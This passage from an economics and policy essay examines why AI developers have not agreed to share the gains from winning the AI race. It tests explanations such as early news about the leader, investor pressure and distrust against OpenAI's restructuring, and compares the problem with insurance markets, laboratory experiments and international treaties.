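OpenAI's promises became weaker as its prospects improved, the sequence O'Keefe and colleagues feared. But the Hirshleifer effect stops parties from signing agreements, whereas OpenAI removed a commitment that investors had signed years earlier. This is better evidence that early promises need enforcement than that late ones are impossible to make.

The absence of other agreements is also hard to explain by early news about who would lead. If knowing the leader were the main obstacle, developers should have been more willing to share when they knew less. Yet none of them adopted the windfall clause in 2020 either, when there was far less evidence about who would lead. Perhaps they were not very risk-averse, or thought a windfall too remote to justify an agreement. Each may also have expected to win.

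Investor pressure is the explanation for OpenAI's restructuring with the most direct evidence, because an investor made funding conditional on it. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that SoftBank had approved $22.5 billion of funding a few days earlier, on condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring. OpenAI had said beforehand that the restructuring would let it raise the capital its mission required, and Fortune (2025) reported that the deal with Microsoft lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital.

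Investors don't always get what they want. According to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026), OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. But the delay did not bring back the profit cap, and Not For Private Gain cites reports that the company plans to go public in 2027 or sooner.

Investor pressure is also hard to separate from OpenAI's prospects. A cap of 100 times an investment costs investors nothing if they don't expect to earn that much. At the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, someone who had invested when the company was worth $5 billion would already have reached the cap, ignoring dilution. By then, investors had a reason to oppose the caps whether or not they thought OpenAI would beat its rivals.

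OpenAI can become much more valuable without becoming more likely to win. By September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion, about 50% more than 11 months earlier. That increase might reflect better odds of winning, a larger expected market for AI, or both.

The distinction between mutual insurance and a one-way promise to the public matters because a larger prize affects them differently. It does not undermine mutual insurance. In the two-firm example with square-root utility, the favourite starts refusing an even split when its chance of winning reaches about 71%, whether the prize is 100 or 100 billion. In Moorhouse's logarithmic model, where the loser keeps one unit, a larger prize makes the favourite slightly more willing to split it. But a larger prize makes a one-way promise more expensive, since the firm gives away more and gets no more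 in return.

OpenAI's two pledges offer a rough test of whether firms drop such commitments because their odds of winning change. A firm should want to escape a profit cap when it becomes more confident of winning, and to escape a merge-and-assist pledge when it becomes less confident. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025 and left the pledge out of its principles the following April. A change in its odds would explain one of these decisions but not easily both, unless its position reversed within six months. A larger prize explains both, because the firm would then give up more by sharing profits or leaving the race.

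This test is weaker than it seems because the pledge is still in the Charter, and Altman may have left it out of a short list of principles for reasons unrelated to the race. The current rankings describe OpenAI's position in November, so they can't show whether it felt less secure in April.

**Distrust.** Rival AI developers have struggled to reach even agreements that would not redistribute profits. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to agreeing to test each other's models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) writes that the deal fell through after reaching the contract stage, and he blames a trap that he thinks no voluntary safety agreement can escape. The Hirshleifer effect, in which early news destroys opportunities for insurance, could not have caused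 the failure because neither company would have been insuring the other.

Ordinary commercial contracts have failed too. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. A company that doesn't trust a rival to follow a supply contract is unlikely to trust it to hand over half the gains from AGI.

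Distrust is a much better explanation for why developers have never agreed to pay one another than for the end of the profit cap, which it can't explain because the cap did not depend on a rival keeping its word.

**Legal constraints.** Competition law is also a limited explanation. The lawsuit that Stan describes, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, gives companies a reason to avoid making promises to each other. But competition law hardly restricts promises that a company makes alone, so if it were the explanation, the profit cap and the merge-and-assist pledge should have survived. State law favored keeping the pledge, since OpenAI kept the Charter because the two attorneys general insisted on it.

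The table sets out how promises should have changed if each explanation were the main one.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| News about who will win | The likely winner backs out of paying, while likely losers still offer to share | OpenAI dropped its cap, but no developer, leading or trailing, has offered a rival a mutual deal |
| Investor pressure | Promises weaken when a company raises money, whatever its rank | SoftBank's funding depended on the restructuring |
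| A larger prize | Companies weaken one-way promises at about the same time, whether ahead or behind | OpenAI loosened both of its promises within six months; few others had comparable promises to loosen |
| Distrust | Rivals fail to agree even when no profits are at stake | The deal between OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models collapsed |
| Competition law | Companies avoid mutual promises but keep the ones they made alone | No mutual deals, but OpenAI removed a cap it had adopted alone |

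Investor pressure and the growing potential rewards of AI fit OpenAI's decisions best, and distrust and competition law help explain the lack of benefit-sharing agreements between companies. The Hirshleifer effect could have contributed to OpenAI's decisions or to the lack of agreements, but both can be explained without it.

Clearer evidence would come from a developer that offered to share gains with a rival while the two were about even, then withdrew the offer after a public test showed it was well ahead. The amount at stake and the terms of its funding would have to stay roughly the same, and the rival would have to remain willing to sign. No developer has yet made such an offer in public, so there has been no agreement of this kind for the effect to prevent.

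## What insurance markets and international treaties show

Unlike AI developers, insurers and their customers share risks every day, and news about those risks keeps arriving. Economists have estimated the harm this news does. Governments negotiating over the climate, Antarctica and the deep seabed have also had to decide whether to commit before they knew who would gain.

### The cost of becoming a bad risk

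Most health insurance policies last a year, but an illness can last a lifetime. If a woman develops diabetes in March, her policy pays for her treatment until December, but an insurer free to set its own prices will then charge her more. Economists call this reclassification risk, the risk that news about a person's health or prospects raises the price of future insurance. She and her insurer both have the news before they agree on next year's contract, as the two farmers had the flood forecast, so she can still insure against what is uncertain about next year but not against having become ill.

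Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015) estimated what this costs in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*. They had three years of insurance choices and medical claims from a large employer, and used the choices to work out how risk-averse the employees were. A typical employee would refuse a coin toss that paid $1,000 for heads if tails cost more than $693. They then simulated a market in which about 10,000 people aged 25 to 65 each had to buy either a generous plan, covering about 90% of medical costs, or a basic one, covering about 60%.

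When insurers had to charge everyone the same price, the market for the generous plan collapsed. The plan attracted the sickest people, which raised its price and drove others away, until the whole population was in the basic plan at $4,051 a year. This adverse selection cost each person the equivalent of $619 a year.

Handel and colleagues then let insurers sort people into four equal groups by their expected medical costs. The basic plan cost $289 a year for the healthiest group, $1,467 and $4,577 for the middle two, and $9,802 for the sickest. These prices average $4,034, almost the same as the single price, so people as a whole paid no more than before. But a 25-year-old doesn't know which group she will be in at 50. A person with median risk aversion would pay $3,082 every year until 65 to live under the single price instead. That is five times the loss from adverse selection and about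 half of average medical spending.

Giving insurers more information reduced adverse selection but increased reclassification risk. When insurers could use everything in the health records, 73% of people bought the generous plan, but the loss from reclassification risk was larger than the gain from reducing adverse selection.

Only about 24% of the variation in people's medical spending was predictable when they chose a plan, so most of the risk remained insurable. A weak signal also left most of the insurance intact in the two-firm example, where it did little harm. In health insurance the harm was large, because the predictable part of spending was worth thousands of dollars and insurers repriced it every year. AI developers that negotiated a sharing agreement one year at a time would have the same problem, even if no single year's news showed who would win.

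These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions. The loss is smaller for people whose pay rises with age, because pricing by health gives them cheap insurance while they are young and relatively poor. Bundorf, Levin and Mahoney had earlier found much smaller losses. Handel and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a cheap alternative plan that people in the earlier study could always switch to, and partly to that study's younger and healthier population.

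The single price also works only because everyone in the simulation has to buy a plan. Otherwise the healthiest quarter would have a strong reason to leave, since they pay $4,051 for cover that costs $289 to provide. By making insurance compulsory, a government can impose the agreement its citizens would have signed before they knew their own health. It could similarly tax whichever of its AI companies earned a windfall, but no government can impose such an agreement on both the United States and China.

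### Paying before the news arrives

Life insurers have found a partial solution that doesn't need compulsion. Their customers can stop paying at any time, so an insurer can't rely on people who stay healthy to keep subsidising those who fall ill. In *The Role of Commitment in Dynamic Contracts*, Hendel and Lizzeri found that every type of long-term contract they examined charged customers more at the start than their current risk justified.

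Suppose healthy customers cost an insurer an average of $100 each per year, but half of them will fall ill by next year and then cost $500 each. The average cost next year will be $300, but if the insurer charges everyone that much, the healthy half will leave for a competitor that offers them $100. The insurer can instead charge everyone $300 this year and promise to renew the policy for $100 whatever happens. Nobody then has a reason to leave, and customers who fall ill still pay only $100. Everyone has already shared the extra cost of illness, before anyone knew who would fall ill.

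The same design could work in health insurance. Handel, Hendel and Whinston found in *The Welfare Effects of Long-Term Health Insurance Contracts* that contracts binding only the insurer could remove much of the reclassification risk. These contracts were close to ideal for people with steady incomes. People with growing incomes gained less and preferred a single price for everyone, because the contracts made them pay in advance, when they had the least to spare.

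An AI developer is in an extreme version of that position, since it hopes to have vastly more money later than it has now. An insurer can also spread the cost of treating a few sick customers over thousands of healthy ones, whereas two rival developers can share the risk only with each other. The money to pay the loser has to come out of a prize that doesn't exist yet.

Rival developers could make deposits to back a benefit-sharing agreement. Karaivanov (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment*, models an insurance platform that holds part of a customer's income in escrow. The escrow makes leaving less tempting, and under some conditions it allows full insurance. It doesn't help if the customer can hide income from the platform. A deposit could therefore help hold a winning developer to its promise, but it would not stop the developer from hiding how much it had won.

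Even a small deposit is worth something to a party that might otherwise lose nearly everything. Suppose each side in Moorhouse's logarithmic example deposits one of its 10 units, and the loser, who would otherwise end up with 1, collects the winner's deposit. At even odds, each side's certainty equivalent rises from 100 to about 141. That is a large gain from a one-unit deposit, but an even split would raise the certainty equivalent to 5,000. The deposit would also have to be held where a country with a decisive strategic advantage could not take it back.

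### Genetic tests

A genetic test can reveal a health risk decades before any illness. Its effect on insurance depends on who sees the result. In *How is the Trade-off between Adverse Selection and Discrimination Risk Affected by Genetic Testing?*, Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla (2017) compare two kinds of law. Under a disclosure duty, people choose whether to take a test but must show insurers any results they have. Under a consent law, they may keep results private.

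Suppose one person in five carries a gene that raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 50%, and the disease costs $100,000 to treat. If nobody gets tested for the gene, a fair premium is $18,000 for everyone.

If customers must disclose test results to the insurer, a person who takes the test will pay either $10,000 or $50,000. The average is still $18,000, so a risk-averse person who has no other use for the result will refuse the test. This is the Hirshleifer effect, because the insurer and the customer both learn the result. Unlike the two farmers, each person can avoid the harm by not taking the test.

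Under a consent law, people with good results show them and pay $10,000, while carriers pretend they never took the test. If half the population takes it, the insurer can't tell untested people from carriers hiding their results, and has to charge them all about $23,300. Testing then seems risk-free, because a person with a bad result pays no more than someone who didn't test. But if everyone tests for that reason, only carriers remain in this group and the premium reaches $50,000. Hiding results then destroys the insurance as completely as sharing them would have, and people can no longer protect themselves by agreeing with each other not to test.

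Bardey and colleagues tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment that did not mention health. Participants chose between a sure payment, which stood for not testing, and a gamble, which stood for testing. The researchers varied the cost of the test and the number of people hiding bad results. Under the disclosure duty, most participants refused the test even when it was cheap. More took it under the consent law. In the researchers' model, the test has medical value because people without the gene can skip preventive effort, so refusing it preserves insurance but wastes useful information.

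Many countries go further and stop insurers from using genetic results at all. In a 2012 survey that Bardey and colleagues cite, these included France, Italy, Norway and, for health insurance, the United States. Germany, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had a disclosure duty, and the Netherlands and Switzerland had consent laws. A ban keeps the price the same for people with good and bad results, but it leads to the adverse selection that Bostrom described.

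A rule that AI developers must publish any comparison between their systems and a rival's would most closely resemble a duty to disclose genetic test results to insurers. Unless the rule also required comparisons, developers might make fewer of them. The effect would probably be weaker than in genetic testing, because a person can live for years without being tested, but a developer has to measure its systems to improve them.

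Rivals could also copy the ban by agreeing that test results will never change the terms of their agreement. That would protect existing signatories from reclassification, but it would not make a developer with excellent results sign.

### Sharing before and after the news in the laboratory

Two laboratory experiments come close to the farmers' situation, although neither let participants negotiate new terms once they had the news.

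*In Front of and Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Bjerk, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants earned money by completing tasks, with some randomly receiving more per task than others. Each proposed how much of the group's earnings to redistribute, and Bjerk put one randomly chosen proposal into effect. Among participants who made their proposals before doing the tasks, more than 85% wanted some sharing, but fewer than 10% wanted to share everything equally. Among those who made their proposals after learning what everyone had earned, about 70% chose either no sharing or complete sharing. Most people in the top half of earners proposed no sharing, and most in the bottom half proposed complete sharing.

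So most participants seem to have wanted insurance more than fairness. It made no difference whether people had earned their money by answering questions correctly or received it at random. But when participants could exchange anonymous messages before making their proposals, many more of the high earners offered to share a lot. News about who had won was therefore less damaging when winners and losers could communicate, even though their messages weren't binding.

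Bjerk found a similar pattern in American survey data. People with high incomes become less supportive of redistribution as they age, and people with low incomes become more supportive. One would expect this if people were learning where they would end up in the income distribution, though much else changes with age.

The news in Bjerk's experiment removed all uncertainty, whereas *An Experimental Investigation of Risk Sharing and Adverse Selection* (Tausch, Potters and Riedl, 2013) studied people who knew only their odds. The experiment put 120 students into groups of three. Each student would receive either 130 or 20 tokens and decided in advance what fraction to put into a common pool. When all three had a 50% chance of receiving 130, they pooled about 52% on average. In another version, the chances were 80%, 50% and 20%, and everyone knew who had which. Students with an 80% chance pooled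 17.9%, those with a 50% chance 36.5% and those with a 20% chance 77.4%.

Tausch and colleagues call this adverse selection, although no information was hidden. In the terms used for the two firms, the students had received a public signal, and the favourites responded by pooling less. The expected share of the group's income that went into the pool fell from about 52% to 35%. The students with even odds also pooled less than they did when everyone's odds were equal, because they expected the favourites to contribute less.

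The favourites had a good reason to hold back, since pooling everything would have cut their average income from 108 tokens to 75. The rules divided the pool in proportion to the fraction each student put in, regardless of the student's odds, so a favourite couldn't negotiate a larger share. The experiment probably overstates how much insurance real negotiators would lose, because they could change the split, as the two firms could.

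Students who were favourites also pooled something when the theory predicted they would pool nothing, and students with equal odds pooled less than the full amount it predicted. News about who was ahead therefore did less damage than predicted, partly because the students had less insurance to begin with.

### Countries that learn before or after they join

Negotiators of environmental treaties have long disagreed about whether to wait for better science. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) describes two views. The political scientist Oran Young argued that countries agree more easily before they know who will win or lose, while the economist Richard Cooper thought they would act together only once most of the uncertainty was gone.

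In Kolstad and Ulph's model, countries first decide whether to join a treaty and then whether to pollute. Members do what is best for the members as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. No court can enforce the treaty, so it lasts only if each member prefers to stay. Pollution harms all countries equally, but they don't know how much.

Suppose there are 20 countries. Polluting gives a country a benefit of 1 unit but does either 0.1 or 0.25 units of damage to every country, including itself, with equal chances. Treaty members will stop polluting only if there are enough of them that each avoids at least as much damage as the benefit it gives up. That takes 10 members if the damage is 0.1 and only 4 if it is 0.25. The treaty never grows beyond the minimum, because any extra country would rather stay outside and benefit from the members' restraint.

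If the countries learn the damage before joining, the treaty therefore has 10 members when the damage is mild and 4 when it is severe. If they never learn it, they act on the average damage of 0.175, and the treaty has 6 members. Learning produces a larger treaty on average, but the net loss from pollution rises from 35 to 37 because the treaty is smallest when the damage is worst. If countries join first and learn the damage before deciding whether to pollute, the treaty has 4 members, who do nothing if the damage is mild, and the average loss is higher still, at 42.

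Kolstad and Ulph conclude that learning generally makes the world worse off, and they cite Hirshleifer for an early example of information with negative value. The harm they describe comes from news changing how many countries are willing to act. This mechanism differs from Hirshleifer's because the countries all suffer together and so have no insurance to offer one another.

The result also depends on countries having to choose between polluting fully and not at all. *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) lets each country cut its pollution by any amount. In this model, news about how much everyone will benefit from cuts makes the countries better off, because they can cut more when cuts are worth more.

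News about who will benefit is more likely to reduce participation. Na and Shin had already shown this for three countries that knew the total benefit of a treaty but not how it would be divided. All three joined if they didn't know their own shares, but at most two joined if they did. Finus and Pintassilgo extended the analysis to any number of countries and let members pay one another.

Suppose four countries can cut pollution. Each unit cut by any country will be worth 1 to one country, 2 to another, 3 to another and 4 to the last, but nobody knows which country will get which benefit. Cutting pollution costs a country half the square of the amount it cuts, so cutting 4 units costs 8. The table shows the average net benefit to all four countries combined.

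| When countries learn their own benefit | Without payments between members | With payments between members |
|---|---|---|
| Before joining | 118.5 | 160 |
| After joining, before choosing their cuts | 160 | 160 |
| Never | 162.5 | 162.5 |

If the countries learn their benefits first and members can't pay one another, only the two with the most to gain form a treaty. The others would have to make the same cuts for much less benefit, so they stay out. In every other case in the table, three countries join. None of these treaties is very good compared with the best possible result, which is 200 when all four cooperate.

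Payments restore almost all the gains lost to early news, because a country with little to gain can join and receive compensation. With at least 10 countries, payments make it best to learn first. A group of very different countries has more to gain from cooperating, and payments let it share those gains widely enough to keep more members. Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, likewise viewed learning much more favorably when they used a richer climate model with different world regions and allowed payments.

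Countries are usually uncertain about both the total benefit and how it will be divided. When Finus and Pintassilgo's model includes both uncertainties but no payments between countries, learning before joining gives the worst result with fewer than 29 countries. When the model allows payments, learning before joining gives the best result with five or more countries.

Finus and Pintassilgo think that uncertainty purely about who will gain, their most pessimistic case, is very unlikely for climate change. It may fit the AI race better, because rivals mostly agree that the prize will be large but disagree about who will get it.

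The remedy in these models is the same one that helped the two firms, changing the terms when the parties' prospects change. But the countries in the models are risk-neutral, so payments only have to make up for an unequal division of the benefits, not for lost insurance. The models also assume that members always make promised payments.

### The Antarctic Treaty

Moorhouse uses the Antarctic Treaty as a precedent for negotiating in stages. Twelve countries signed it in December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and kept the option of making their own.

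Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty leaves every territorial claim as it was and provides that nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. Building more stations therefore gives a country no legal advantage over its rivals. The treaty also bans military activity and lets the parties inspect one another's bases.

From 1991, when the treaty had been in force for 30 years, any country with a vote under it could call a conference to review it. None did so when the date came, and the race for bargaining position that Moorhouse fears near the end of a temporary agreement didn't happen.

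One reason is that the treaty was not due to expire, so a country that had grown stronger couldn't get better terms by waiting. It would have had to leave or persuade the others to amend the treaty. Rival AI developers could copy this by having the existing terms continue unless all of them agree to a change, instead of renegotiating at each stage.

The other reason is that very little new information emerged. In the 1980s the parties negotiated rules for mining, although nobody had found a deposit worth working. They adopted a convention in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining instead. From 2048, countries may call for a review of how that agreement works. The treaty has never been tested by the discovery of a huge oilfield under one country's claim, and the mining ban gives countries less reason to look for one.

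This makes Antarctica weak evidence that an agreement can last after the parties learn who has won. AI rivals should expect far more such news over 30 years. They would also find it hard to copy Article IV. Countries could agree to ignore a new Antarctic base because its main value was to support a legal claim, but a much better AI system gives its owner power whether or not anyone recognises it.

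### Mining the deep seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is closer to a benefit-sharing agreement, and its history is less encouraging. Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In the convention, adopted in 1982, countries declared the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind and set out how miners would share the proceeds.

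The terms were generous to countries that could not mine. A mining company could pay the new International Seabed Authority 5% of the value of its metals, rising to 12% after ten years, or it could pay a smaller charge plus a share of its net proceeds. That share started at 35% and could reach 70% if the mine was very profitable, so this option, like the windfall clause, took more from the most successful companies. Miners also had to sell their technology to the Authority's own mining company, called the Enterprise, and accept limits on production.

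By 1982 only a few industrial countries had companies with the technology, so there was little doubt about who would pay. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, but nearly all of them came from developing countries, which were likely to receive payments. Their agreement was of little use without the countries likely to make those payments.

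In July 1994, a few months before the convention took effect, governments agreed to revise it. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology and the limits on production, and they replaced the fixed scale of payments with a principle that payments should be similar to those for mining on land. They also gave the largest economies more influence over the Authority's decisions. Germany and Britain then joined. The United States signed the revised terms, but the Senate did not approve the convention.

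This looks like the two-firm example after an 80% signal. The favourites rejected terms that they might have accepted before anyone knew who could mine, and some of them later agreed to share on terms that suited them better. But the industrial countries had other objections too. The Reagan administration opposed the compulsory technology sales and the voting rules on principle, and might have opposed them even without knowing which countries could mine. Seabed mining also looked much less profitable by 1994, so both sides had less to lose by compromising.

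The countries with mining technology also needed other countries to recognise their companies' rights to mining sites. Without that recognition, a company will hesitate to invest heavily in a mine, so even a clear leader benefits from a widely accepted treaty. An AI developer doesn't need anyone's recognition to use its own system. It may need other countries' chips, customers or electricity, which would give those countries some bargaining power, but probably less as the developer's lead grew.

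One part of the seabed rules works even when everyone knows who is ahead. A company that applies to mine must generally propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority chooses one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company gets the other. The company has to divide the area fairly because it doesn't know which part it will keep. This veil of ignorance comes from the rule itself, so news about the company's prospects doesn't remove it.

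A leading AI state could use the same method to share things that are easy to divide, such as data centres, by drawing up two lists and letting the other side choose. That would prevent the leader from handing over only its worst equipment, but it would not give the leader a reason to share half of its data centres in the first place.

### Rivals who can change the odds

The two farmers can't move the river, and a person has only limited control over how her genes affect her. But AI developers help determine who wins, so they can make the harm from late agreements worse.

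Suppose the two firms know that a public signal will soon make one of them an 80% favourite, and that they will then divide the prize 80/20. Each firm's prospects are worth 45 to it if it does nothing. A firm can spend 4 on a rushed release to raise its chance of becoming the favourite from 50% to 60%, which is worth the money. The other firm has the same incentive, but if both spend, each firm's chance is 50% again and its prospects are worth only about 40. If they had signed an even split before the signal, each would have had 50 and no reason to pay for the release.

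When customers can affect the outcome, insurers also worry that those with full insurance will take less care, so they usually leave customers with part of the loss. The basic plan in Handel and colleagues' simulation, for example, made people pay the first $3,000 of their medical costs each year. Rivals could do the same with an 80/20 split in favour of the winner. Each firm would still have a strong reason to try to win, and at even odds the split would provide four-fifths of the benefit of an equal split.

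How much effort an agreement should preserve depends on what the effort achieves. If developers would work to make their systems more useful, losing that effort reduces the prize for everyone. If they would try to overtake each other by skipping safety tests, as in Armstrong's model of the race, they are better off when each has less reason to win.
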